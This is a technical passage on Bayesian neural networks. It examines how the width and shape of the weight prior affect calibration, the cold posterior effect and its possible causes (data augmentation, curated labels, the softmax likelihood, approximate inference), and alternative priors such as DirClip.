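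Temperature scaling cannot make the MAP estimate's predictions match the vote everywhere. At a prior variance of 10,000, dividing the MAP logits by 3.8 matches the vote at $-30$ degrees. But it also gives the training point $(1,0)$ a positive-class probability of 0.87, although every classifier in the vote labels that point positive.

Averaging over the posterior does not prevent high confidence where the posterior samples agree on the class. Under a wide prior, they all predict the same class for any test point between the two training points, so the averaged confidence there is close to 1. In a model with a single weight, the samples can disagree only if the weight's sign varies, and one pair of consistent training points determines the sign. The one-weight classifier described earlier therefore gave a confidence of 0.996 under a prior with a standard deviation of 100, even though it averaged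 over the posterior.

### When a vote is calibrated

The confidence of a vote is the share of voters who choose the majority label, and its accuracy is the share of test cases in which that label is correct. A vote is therefore calibrated on average when the majority label matches the true label as often as it matches the choice of a random voter.

Bayes' rule guarantees that averaging over the whole posterior gives calibrated predictions if the prior and the likelihood are right. In the linear example, that means the true direction was drawn at random and the labels contain no errors. The true classifier is then equally likely to be any of the classifiers being averaged. If a tenth of all labels are wrong by chance, a small training set may still be separable, and the classifiers will vote unanimously in regions where only 90 per cent of labels match their vote. Using a very wide prior therefore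 amounts to assuming that labels are almost free of noise.

A vote can also be underconfident, even when every voter is overconfident. Suppose three classifiers are always certain, but each is right only 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent in a two-class task, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. All three agree in 52 per cent of cases and split two to one in the rest, so the average confidence is 84 per cent, which is lower than the majority's accuracy. If they always made the same mistakes, the average would be as overconfident as its members.

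### What carries over to networks

The derivation also works for a ReLU network without biases, because widening the prior scales up all its logits, as shown earlier. Under a very wide prior, the Bayesian average approaches a vote among the networks that classify every training example correctly, weighted by how often the original prior produces them. Adding biases changes this result little if their prior widens at the same rate. The signal then outgrows the biases in every layer after the first, so only the first layer's biases still affect the predictions.

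The geometry of linear classifiers does not carry over to multilayer networks. In the linear case, the error-free classifiers form one cone, and a single classifier near its centre can often reproduce the posterior's majority vote. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (2021) uses the posterior's centre of mass for this, and notes that the match is exact when the posterior is symmetric about that point, which is a strong assumption. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* finds that a central classifier generalises as well as the Bayesian vote for a single-layer perceptron but not for two-layer networks, except the parity machine, where changing any one hidden unit flips the output. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* likewise observes that one network usually cannot reproduce the vote.

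The second difference is that a network has many more weights than the data determine. The smallest example has three inputs. The training points are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, so the third weight has no effect in training, and the test point is $(1,0,1)$. The MAP estimate sets the third weight to zero and, at a prior variance of 10,000, gives a confidence of 0.999. In the Bayesian average, the third weight keeps its prior distribution, so it is often negative enough to outweigh the first, and the averaged confidence is 0.75.

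Kobialka and colleagues show a similar effect in neural networks. They approximate the posterior near a good solution by a Gaussian, whose variance equals the prior variance along directions in weight space that leave the outputs on the training data unchanged to first order. In samples from networks with one hidden layer, such directions became more common as the networks grew, and nearly every sample from large networks had some. A wider prior therefore lets the network's predictions vary more on unfamiliar inputs, however much familiar data it has seen.

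A real network may also be far from the voting limit. Networks that classify every training example correctly can be an extremely small fraction of those a prior produces, and allowing one training error may enlarge the set enormously. The network reaches the limit only when the logits are so large that the penalty for one error outweighs the number of extra networks that error admits. At moderate prior widths, a typical posterior sample may fit the training data imperfectly and with limited confidence, so only experiments can show how close a given network is to the limit.

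### Varying the prior under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The main experiment is by Izmailov and colleagues, who ran HMC on 512 TPU devices to avoid most of the error introduced by methods that need less computation. Their two main networks were a 20-layer ResNet, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation, and a network with a convolutional layer and a recurrent layer, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The main CIFAR-10 run produced 720 samples from three chains. Each sample took about an hour and 70,248 gradient computations on the full training set, and the whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

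The samples appear to represent the predictions well. On a standard diagnostic that compares variation between chains with variation within each one, about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB were close to convergence. Some individual weights were not, but that matters less for a study of confidence.

They tested several variances for the Gaussian prior, running one chain of 40 samples for each. Too small a variance hurt performance, which they attribute to excessive regularisation. A large variance did much less harm. Performance was strong over a wide range, and every variance they tried did better than the same network trained with stochastic gradient descent.

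Their explanation is similar to the voting-limit argument. A large prior variance expresses a belief that the true classifier is confident. The network can fit the training data as closely as needed, so the data are consistent with that belief, and the posterior consists mostly of very confident networks. Once the prior is wide enough that their predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, widening it further has little effect. Individual networks may be badly overconfident, but their average can still be well calibrated because they disagree on hard images.

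As evidence, they plot the probability that each of 100 successive HMC samples gave to the correct class for eight test images. For some images, nearly every sample gave a probability near 1. For others, the probability moved between values near 0, near 1 and in between. This shows that confident samples can disagree. But all the samples used a prior with variance 1/5, so the plot doesn't show that samples become more confident as the prior widens, which would explain the flat curve.

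Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tested that step with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. As the prior's standard deviation increased, the confidence of networks drawn from it rose steadily from near 10 per cent, the minimum with ten classes, towards certainty. The posterior's confidence hardly changed, and at $T=1$ it was low for every prior width they tried. They conclude that a prior which produces confident networks does not guarantee a confident posterior.

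Both papers report that the width of the prior matters little after training, but Marek and colleagues did not find the saturated networks that the explanation requires. This could be because they used stochastic-gradient sampling instead of full HMC, and data augmentation, which makes the model underfit at $T=1$. Neither paper rules out that a wide enough prior would turn the posterior average into a vote, but the ResNet results give no sign that this had happened.

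Normalisation also helps explain the flat curve on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues used filter response normalisation, which, like batch normalisation, makes the scale of a filter's weights almost irrelevant. The prior's width can therefore act mainly through the last layer and a few scaling parameters. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the film review network has no such layers and its performance was also robust to the prior's width. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about small networks without normalisation.

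With the sweep's 40 samples, a vote of 2/3 has a standard error of about 0.07 even if the samples are independent, and samples from one chain usually are not. This noise could easily hide small effects of the prior on calibration. The priors that Izmailov and colleagues call vague were also not extremely wide. When they tuned the variance for validation accuracy, they considered values between 0.01 and 1 and chose 1/5 for both CIFAR data sets and 1/40 for IMDB. With the number of CIFAR images they used, a variance of 1/5 still corresponds to a weight decay about a quarter of the common value of 0.0005.

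Wider priors require more computation, which discourages their use. For each sample, HMC simulates a particle over a distance proportional to the prior's standard deviation, because the prior was found to largely determine the scale of the posterior. At a fixed step size, a prior with 100 times the variance therefore needs ten times as many steps per sample. With a flat prior, the recommended distance would be infinite.

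### The shape of the prior

Izmailov and colleagues also changed the shape of the prior on the film reviews while keeping its scale similar. The logistic prior resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. The mixture combines two Gaussians with variances of 1/40 and 1/160. Each result is an average over 80 samples from one chain:

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1/40 | 0.866 | 0.029 | 0.311 |
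| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic, variance 1/40 | 0.869 | 0.024 | 0.304 |

The logistic prior was best on all three measures, but only slightly. The mixture had a lower ECE than the Gaussian but a worse NLL. The table gives no estimate of the variation between runs, and a difference of 0.005 in ECE from a single chain is not a basis for choosing a prior. All three priors have a similar scale, so the experiment does not test wide priors.

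A larger comparison gives the same impression, though only for approximate methods. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with three runs per configuration and no data augmentation. The curves for the four priors largely overlapped on accuracy, NLL, ECE and the root of the Brier score, while changing the inference method made a much larger difference. The scale of each prior was fixed, so this study does not test width either.

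Izmailov and colleagues conclude more broadly that the architecture matters more than the distribution of the weights, because the prior over functions depends on both. Their evidence is that changing the weight prior had little effect, and they assume that changing the architecture has a large effect.

### Underconfident averages and overconfident networks

Izmailov and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the HMC average's confidence was below its accuracy, whereas ordinary training gave a very overconfident network. The average was also more accurate, at 89.6 per cent against 83.4 per cent for the single network. They used a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5, so these results apply to a moderately wide prior, not a flat one.

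The reasoning about votes explains how the average can be underconfident. Individual HMC samples are reportedly worse classifiers than networks from ordinary training, because they have a higher training loss. But the majority vote of several hundred samples is much better than a typical sample. The true label therefore agrees with the majority more often than a typical sample does, so the average's confidence is lower than its accuracy.

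HMC approximated the posterior most faithfully, but an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks and mean-field variational inference both had calibration curves closer to the diagonal. The predictions of mean-field inference differed more from HMC's than those of any other approximate method except a single network. The good calibration of mean-field inference on this task therefore comes from the approximation, and doesn't show that the exact posterior under the same prior would be calibrated.

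*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020) compares posterior averaging with training a single network. As the number of filters goes to infinity, the prior over a convolutional network's outputs becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose posterior is practical to sample. The study sampled this posterior and trained an ordinary convolutional network with the same hyperparameters. On clean test data, the trained network was overconfident and had a worse ECE and Brier score than the Gaussian process. Tuning the network's hyperparameters improved its accuracy but left its calibration broadly the same. The paper concludes that the overconfidence came partly from training for a MAP estimate, not only from the prior. The comparison is imperfect because a finite network can learn features that its infinite counterpart cannot.

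Averaging does not guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and added random noise to the test images. At a noise level where the ordinary network still classified nearly 60 per cent of images correctly, a single HMC sample classified about 20 per cent correctly. Neither averaging the samples nor changing the width of the prior closed the gap. The three-input example suggests one possible cause. Noise activates inputs that were rarely active in training, and the weights on those inputs still have roughly their prior distribution.

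### Uniform priors under posterior sampling

Silvestro and Andermann (2020), in *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, provide the most direct test of a uniform prior. They sampled the posterior of small fully connected ReLU networks under four priors: uniform between $-5$ and $5$, standard Gaussian, Laplace, and Cauchy truncated at $\pm 5$. Each run took 100 million steps of a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which proposes a change to the weights and accepts or rejects it according to the posterior density. They kept 5,000 samples for prediction.

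They left some classes out of training and counted how often the network gave one of the known classes a posterior probability above 0.95. For inputs from known classes, such a prediction can be right or wrong. For the left-out classes it is always wrong. The four data sets were chemical measurements of wines, genetic sequences of influenza viruses, simulated data with overlapping classes, and a small subset of MNIST with 500 training images from five digits:

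| Data | Prior | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident about an unknown class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Uniform | 100% | 100% | 0% | 4.2% |
| | Gaussian | 100% | 95.4% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Viruses | Uniform | 100% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.4% |
| | Gaussian | 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Simulated | Uniform | 86.3% | 59.8% | 2.2% | 22.8% |
| | Gaussian | 89.5% | 60.0% | 1.0% | 15.2% |
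| MNIST subset | Uniform | 91.4% | 53.5% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| | Gaussian | 93.1% | 49.0% | below 0.1% | 4.7% |

The uniform prior did worse than the Gaussian on the two harder tasks, where it made more confident mistakes on both known and unknown classes. On the two easy tasks, it was less often confident about unknown classes. No prior was best on every task, and Silvestro and Andermann recommend comparing several priors on validation data.

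They did not report ECE, but the table allows a rough check. If the rates are shares of all test cases, then 96.5 per cent of the confident predictions on the simulated data were right under the uniform prior, and 98.4 per cent under the Gaussian. Both exceed the threshold of 0.95, so neither prior was clearly overconfident on known classes. The uniform prior also did much better on unknown cases than conventional networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which drops random units at prediction time and counts how often the network predicts each class. Those networks were confident about 62.6 per cent of the unknown cases in the simulated data and 30.3 per cent in MNIST.

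The two priors in this experiment differ in width as well as shape. A uniform distribution between $-5$ and $5$ has a standard deviation of 2.9, nearly three times that of the Gaussian, so the results do not show whether a Gaussian of the same width would have done equally badly on the harder tasks. Both priors are also wide in their effect on predictions. Although the MNIST network has only five units in each hidden layer, a typical logit before training has a standard deviation of about 600 under the uniform prior and 25 under the Gaussian, if pixels lie between 0 and 1. Almost all networks drawn from the uniform prior, and most drawn from the Gaussian, therefore assign nearly all the probability for any given digit to one class.

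The sampler also seems not to have fully converged. Silvestro and Andermann sampled from each prior without data and found that some classes were more probable than others. They attribute this to how the inputs interact with the architecture. But their priors treat all output units alike, so under exact sampling every class must have the same prior probability for every input. The imbalance can arise only if the chain produced too few independent networks. Single networks drawn from a wide prior often assign nearly all inputs to one class, so a slowly moving chain would produce this pattern. Some of the smaller differences between priors may therefore come from the sampling.

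*Know What You Don't Flow* (2026) tests a much wider range of Gaussian priors, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1,000, in a Bayesian generative network, which learns a probability distribution instead of a classifier. On a toy problem, the network's reported uncertainty stayed about the same. This is reassuring if the data determine the answer, but it can also mean that the approximation passes on little of the prior's influence. That possibility is hard to dismiss because even a standard deviation of 0.01 had little effect. The experiment doesn't test the calibration of a classifier.

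### What a wide Gaussian can stand in for

Very few studies average over a posterior with a flat prior, mainly because such a prior often gives an improper posterior. None of the studies described here reports the ECE of the average. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) notes that cutting off the flat prior is typically enough to make the posterior proper. Lee bounded the weights at $\pm 100{,}000$, and Silvestro and Andermann at $\pm 5$. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (2024) uses a uniform prior over weight vectors whose absolute values add up to at most 1. It proves that sampling takes polynomial time when the network has enough weights relative to the data, but does not combine this with a guarantee about prediction error. Marek and colleagues use "uniform prior" in a different sense when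 they describe the trained weights that Fortuin and colleagues examined, which came from single networks trained by stochastic gradient descent without weight decay.

A wide Gaussian is a good substitute for a flat prior when the flat prior's posterior exists, as in a linear classifier with contradictory labels that keep the weights from growing without limit. As the Gaussian widens, its posterior approaches the flat one, and the width stops mattering. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) notes that a vague prior can lose its influence when a model has fewer parameters than data. For networks with more parameters than the data determine, it finds that the full Bayesian average may be poorly calibrated.

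When the training data are separable, there is no flat posterior to approach. The predictions can still have a limit, but it depends on the shape of the prior that one widens. In the two-dimensional example, three priors that all become flat near zero give the test point different probabilities:

| Prior, as it widens without limit | Vote for the test point at −30 degrees |
|---|---|
| Laplace on each weight, or uniform inside a diamond | 0.63 |
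| Gaussian, or uniform inside a circle | 0.67 |
| Uniform on each weight, inside a square | 0.71 |

Each prior weights directions differently. A square favours directions near 45 degrees because it extends further along its diagonals than along its axes, while a diamond favours the axes. Using a "non-informative" prior for separable data therefore still involves a choice, though in this example the choice changes the confidence by only 0.08. The difference from the MAP estimate is much larger, since its confidence approaches certainty as the same Gaussian widens.

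In a ReLU network the weights themselves never settle. Kobialka and colleagues prove an exact relation for networks without biases. If $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, with $d_l$ entries, and all weights have prior variance $\sigma^2$, then under the posterior

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W_l\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|W_{l+1}\|^2 = \sigma^2\,(d_l - d_{l+1})$$

whatever the training data. In the small fully connected MNIST network, the first layer has 78,400 weights and the second has 10,000. The expected squared norms of the two layers therefore differ by 68,400 at a prior variance of 1, and by 6.84 million at a variance of 100. More data cannot reduce this difference. A wide Gaussian thus never comes to resemble a flat prior in weight space, and any stability in its results has to come from the predictions.

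A proper Gaussian prior does not guarantee calibration before training either. When classes are equally likely, a classifier's average prediction is calibrated because a symmetric prior gives every class the same average probability. This is not generally true in simulation-based inference, where a network learns to estimate a simulator's unknown parameters from its output. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a Gaussian prior on the weights does not generally give a calibrated average there, whatever its variance. If the average is not calibrated before training, a small amount of data cannot be expected to calibrate it. The same problem affects a classifier with classes of very unequal frequency, because the symmetric prior starts from equal probabilities and only the data can correct them.

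## When the standard posterior predicts badly, is the Gaussian prior to blame?

A Gaussian prior can cause the cold posterior effect, in which a Bayesian network predicts badly at temperature $T=1$ and better at lower temperatures, but it is not the only cause. In the best-known example, data augmentation accounts for most of the effect. Mean-field variational inference can produce it even when the prior is exactly right. An improvement from cooling is therefore weak evidence against the prior until these other causes are ruled out.

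### Worse than ordinary training

Wenzel and colleagues studied a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 images and a network for IMDB film reviews, the two kinds of network that Izmailov and colleagues later sampled with HMC. Both networks had a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on every weight. Wenzel and colleagues drew posterior samples with stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo and averaged the predictions of 27 networks for the images and 7 for the reviews.

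At $T=1$, the ResNet average classified 88.2 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 92.2 per cent for a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly raised its accuracy and lowered its test loss. Even at $T=0.0001$, it outperformed both the $T=1$ average and the single network. The review classifier did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved the ECE and the Brier score on both tasks.

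The single networks had some advantages in this comparison. The ResNet's L2 coefficient of 0.002 came from a recipe tuned for good test performance. On 50,000 images, it corresponds to a prior variance of 0.01 or less, not 1. For the reviews, Wenzel and colleagues reported the single network's best test result from any pass through the data. Comparing temperatures is cleaner because only the temperature changes.

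Other researchers had already cooled their posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. Researchers using variational inference often multiplied the KL term by a factor between 0.00001 and 0.5, which sharpens the likelihood in much the same way. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in Bayesian deep learning that performed well at $T=1$.

### What cooling changes

If the prior and the likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, no prediction method has a better expected log score than the exact Bayesian average at $T=1$. So if cooling consistently improves the log score, the prior, the likelihood or the approximation to the posterior is wrong.

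Cooling changes both the likelihood and the prior: it counts each label $1/T$ times and multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by $T$. When a cold posterior predicts well, we therefore cannot tell which change helped.

Some methods sharpen only the likelihood. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that for Gaussian priors this is practically equivalent to using a cold posterior if one also searches over the prior variance. A cold posterior at temperature $T$ with prior variance $\sigma^2$ is the same as a posterior with a sharpened likelihood and prior variance $T\sigma^2$.

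### Tests of the Gaussian prior

If the prior were simply too wide, narrowing it should remove the advantage of temperatures below $T=1$. Wenzel and colleagues tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10 for the ResNet. The best temperature was well below 1 every time, and with a variance of 0.001 the network performed poorly at every temperature.

They also drew networks from the prior and recorded their predictions on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for nearly all images. Scaling the weights by He's initialisation rule did not help, even with the biases held almost at zero.

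Depth is one reason for this behaviour. ReLU outputs are never negative, so each random layer makes the representations of different inputs more similar. In a wide ReLU network without biases, the hidden representations of two orthogonal inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. The last layer then receives nearly the same input for every image and tends to pick the same class. A ResNet also has skip connections and normalisation, so these figures only illustrate the tendency.

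Such a prior is a strange description of image classifiers, but it need not do harm after 50,000 labelled examples. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* argues that data soon correct the preference for one class. Two further experiments by Wenzel and colleagues looked for damage after training:

- In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, adding layers or units lowered the best temperature. This fits a bad prior, since a larger network leaves more weights for the prior to determine.
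- With less training data, which gives the prior more influence, the two tasks disagreed. The ResNet's average at $T=1$ degraded gracefully while the MAP estimate's test loss rose sharply. For the reviews, the average deteriorated quickly.

Their control experiment used data for which the prior was correct by construction. They drew a small ReLU network with 10 units per layer from a Gaussian prior, used it to label random five-dimensional inputs with one of three classes, and trained networks on 100 of these examples. Networks with the matching prior predicted best at $T=1$, under both HMC and stochastic-gradient sampling. The sampler can therefore work correctly when the model is right, at least in networks this small.

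The design of the control is also evidence against the standard prior. With a variance of 1 on every weight, the network gave all inputs the same label, which made the data useless. Wenzel and colleagues had to use He scaling for the weights and a standard deviation of 0.05 for the biases instead.

### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran the ResNet experiment with the code from Wenzel and colleagues, switching data augmentation and the type of normalisation separately:

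| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ | Test loss at $T=1$ | Test loss at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalisation the network used. The prior was the same throughout, so it alone cannot explain this reversal.

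Augmentation matters because of how the sampler counts the data. At each step it sees a random variant of each image. Over many steps, an image with $K$ variants contributes

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y_i \mid x_i^{(k)}, w)\right)$$

to the likelihood, so all the variants together count as one example. Suppose one network gives the right class probability 0.99 on each of ten variants, and another gives it 0.9. The formula favours the first by a factor of 1.1. Ten independent images would favour it by a factor of 2.6. Marek and colleagues describe the result as undercounting the data, which softens the likelihood and leads to underfitting. Cooling compensates by raising the count.

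Theory does not settle the right count between one and $K$, and Wenzel and colleagues disagreed that the count should change. They showed that the augmented posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior under a different prior. But that prior depends on the training data, and they conceded that such a construction can justify any posterior.

Their stronger reply was that the effect also appears without augmentation. In a ResNet with neither augmentation nor batch normalisation, accuracy was 87.8 per cent at $T=0.019$ and 87.1 per cent at $T=1$, but the test losses were almost identical, and they called the result slightly inconclusive.

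The film review experiments used no augmentation, and the two groups got different results on them. Using the published code with its default settings, Izmailov and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.855 at $T=1$, compared with 0.81 in the original paper. They also ran HMC on this task at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, though colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE. But these runs used a prior variance of 1/50, so they do not show that a variance of 1 is harmless.

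Cooling can also help when the test data differ from the training data. On the noisy MNIST digits, lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed the gap in accuracy between HMC and ordinary training.

### Curated labels

Laurence Aitchison has a different explanation, which Noci and colleagues summarise and test. People who build benchmark data sets often discard images whose class is unclear. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently and it enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability that they agree on the label $y$ is

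$$p(y \mid x, w)^S$$

If each label reflects agreement among $S$ people, its likelihood is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power $S$, so the best temperature should be about $1/S$. The ordinary likelihood treats each label as one person's opinion and underestimates how reliable it is.

Ben Adlam and colleagues make a more general version of the argument for models that assume too much noise. They found a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior can be calculated exactly, so the effect can occur without poor inference.

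For example, if ten measurements of one quantity have a true noise variance of 0.1 but the model assumes 1, the posterior variance of the quantity under a nearly flat prior is 0.1, ten times too large. Setting the posterior temperature $T$ to 0.1 gives the correct value of 0.01.

Noci and colleagues found little sign of this mechanism in real data. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are both curated, yet $T=1$ was close to optimal on both without data augmentation. They then curated data artificially. To imitate $S$ independent labellers, they drew $S$ random labels for each image from a trained network's predicted probabilities, and kept only the images whose labels all agreed. Curating only the training set produced no cold posterior effect, but curating the test set as well did, perhaps because the remaining test images were easy and confident predictions scored well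 on them.

### Small training sets

Noci and colleagues also tested the prior directly by shrinking the training set, which gives the prior more weight. They trained ResNets on random SVHN subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient steps at each size. Cooling helped more as the training set got smaller. Aitchison's theory does not predict this, because a random subset is just as curated as the full dataset.

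They repeated the test on two overlapping clusters of points in the plane, for which the best decision boundary is a straight line. A network with one hidden layer again benefited more from cooling when it had fewer training points. With 32 points, its boundary was simpler at $T=0.01$ than at $T=1$, so the Gaussian prior may give too much weight to complicated functions.

Clean labels also cannot explain why cooling helped in this small example. The clusters have variance 1 and centres at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, so even the best classifier gets about 8 per cent of the points wrong.

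Noci and colleagues conclude that augmentation, artificial curation and a bad prior can each produce the effect on its own, and they expect no simple fix. The subset experiment is their best evidence against the Gaussian prior, but they used only the standard prior with variance 1, so it does not show whether another width would have helped on the small training sets.

### A likelihood with no noise setting

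In regression, the modeller can state how noisy the data are by choosing a noise variance, but the softmax likelihood for classification has no such setting. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, give the example of a few points on the wrong side of an otherwise simple boundary. A standard Bayesian network makes the same predictions whether or not the modeller trusts the labels, even though someone who knows they are correct should want the boundary to bend around these points, and someone who expects mislabelled points should want it to stay simple.

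They calculate how strongly one label constrains a prediction. Suppose all possible sets of probabilities for $C$ classes are equally likely beforehand. After one observed label, the average probability of that class is $2/(C+1)$. Extending the calculation to a cold likelihood gives

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

| Temperature | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
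| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

With 100 classes, the model is only about 2 per cent confident in a label it has just seen. The benchmark labels are almost always right, so Kapoor and colleagues think a cold posterior represents people's beliefs about these data more accurately than $T=1$ does, particularly with augmentation.

The calculation treats each image separately, but a real network shares its weights across images, so thousands of similar examples support each prediction. Kapoor and colleagues note that the actual posterior may therefore be more or less confident than calculated. The softmax likelihood also cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same with and without augmentation. If it alone caused serious underconfidence, cooling should have helped in all four rows of the ResNet table.

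Kapoor and colleagues are also sceptical about blaming the prior. They note that when Fortuin and colleagues changed the shape of the prior, the effect remained in convolutional networks trained with data augmentation. They add that every realistic model is somewhat wrong, so there is no reason to expect $T=1$ to be exactly optimal.

### A prior on confident predictions

A cold likelihood is technically flawed because its class probabilities no longer add up to one. At $T=0.5$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82, while two probabilities of 0.5 become 0.25 each and add up to 0.5. Cooling therefore penalises uncertain predictions whatever the label. This resembles a prior belief that predictions should be confident, and Marek and colleagues tried to express that belief as a proper prior while keeping the likelihood at $T=1$.

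A wider Gaussian does not do this, because in their ResNet its width had almost no effect on posterior confidence. They turned instead to the Dirichlet distribution, which puts a density directly on the predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$ for each training image:

$$\log p(\hat{y}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha - 1)\log \hat{y}_k + \text{constant}$$

With $\alpha$ below 1, the density is high when some probabilities are close to zero. But it has no upper limit, and as a prior on the weights it is improper, like the flat prior. Marek and colleagues fixed this by replacing every $\log \hat{y}_k$ below some value, such as $-10$, with that value. They combine the resulting prior, DirClip, with a Gaussian prior on the weights.

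On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 raised the ResNet's training accuracy from 88 to 99 per cent and its test accuracy from 89 to almost 94 per cent, nearly matching a cold posterior. But sampling from a random starting point worked only for $\alpha$ above 0.8, and below that accuracy fell to 10 per cent. The prior favours any confident prediction, right or wrong. If a network initially gives a wrong class a fairly high probability, a strong enough prior outweighs the label and raises that probability further. With $K$ classes this can happen when $\alpha$ is below $1-2/K$, which is 0.8 for ten classes. Starting from a network that already classified all the training images correctly avoided the problem.

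DirClip is also an indirect way to ask for confidence. With three classes and $\alpha=0.01$, it gives a prediction split almost evenly between two classes about 300 times the density of a prediction that is 99 per cent sure of one class, because the third probability is so tiny. Marek and colleagues therefore propose a second prior that depends only on the largest probability:

$$p(\hat{y}) \propto \left(\max_k \hat{y}_k\right)^{1/T - 1}$$

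When the most probable class is the correct one, multiplying the confidence prior by the ordinary likelihood $\hat{y}_y$ gives exactly the cold likelihood $\hat{y}_y^{1/T}$. A cold posterior therefore approximates an ordinary posterior with the confidence prior and a Gaussian prior of variance $T\sigma^2$. In practice, this ordinary posterior could not be sampled because its density has many local peaks at confident wrong answers.

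These results show that changing the prior can replace cooling, so the gain does not require departing from Bayes' rule. But they do not establish that the Gaussian prior caused the problem, because all the DirClip accuracies come from training with augmentation, and the new prior may have compensated for a softened likelihood. Accuracy is also an incomplete guide to calibration, and DirClip gave a low test likelihood with few posterior samples.

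### The approximation method

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Joshua Cheng, James Odgers and Vincent Fortuin, compares the prior with the inference method as causes. The similar results for its four prior families held at every temperature from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, both in small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and in an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. The effect of cooling depended much more on the inference method:

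| Inference method | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference (two algorithms) | strong improvement | weakest overall, even at its best temperature |
| Laplace approximation with linearised predictions | varied | good NLL, poor ECE |
| Particles that repel one another in weight space | little change | often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Particles that repel one another in their predictions | slight improvement | often as good as ordinary training or better |

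A particle method trains a set of networks together. Each network moves towards high posterior density while a repulsive force keeps it away from the others.

All these methods approximate the same posterior, so if the prior made the exact posterior predict badly, cooling should have helped every accurate method. The comparison therefore suggests that much of the cold posterior effect seen with mean-field inference comes from the approximation. But the particle methods may not be accurate. A small set of networks cannot cover a posterior with thousands of dimensions, and its members may stay near the peaks at every temperature. The particle methods may be stable only because they miss the part of the posterior that temperature changes.

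The ECE results need care because the study chose learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for validation accuracy alone. It attributes spikes in the Laplace curves for NLL and ECE to this choice. The finding about priors may not extend to stochastic-gradient sampling, where Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors could help. In practice, it is better to choose the inference method and tune the temperature before trying different prior families.

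### Why mean-field inference can be underconfident

Mean-field inference has a reputation for overconfidence because it underestimates the variance of the weights. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can overestimate the variance of the predictions at the same time. The proof covers linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood.

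Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, $s^2$ the noise variance and $\sigma^2$ the prior variance. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma = A^{-1}, \qquad A = \frac{X^\top X}{s^2} + \frac{I}{\sigma^2}$$

Mean-field inference finds the right mean, but it gives weight $j$ the variance $1/A_{jj}$, which is the variance the weight would have if all the other weights were known.

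Suppose two inputs always have the same value. The data then determine only the sum of their weights. In the exact posterior, a high value of one weight goes with a low value of the other, and the errors cancel in the prediction. Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent, so the errors no longer cancel.

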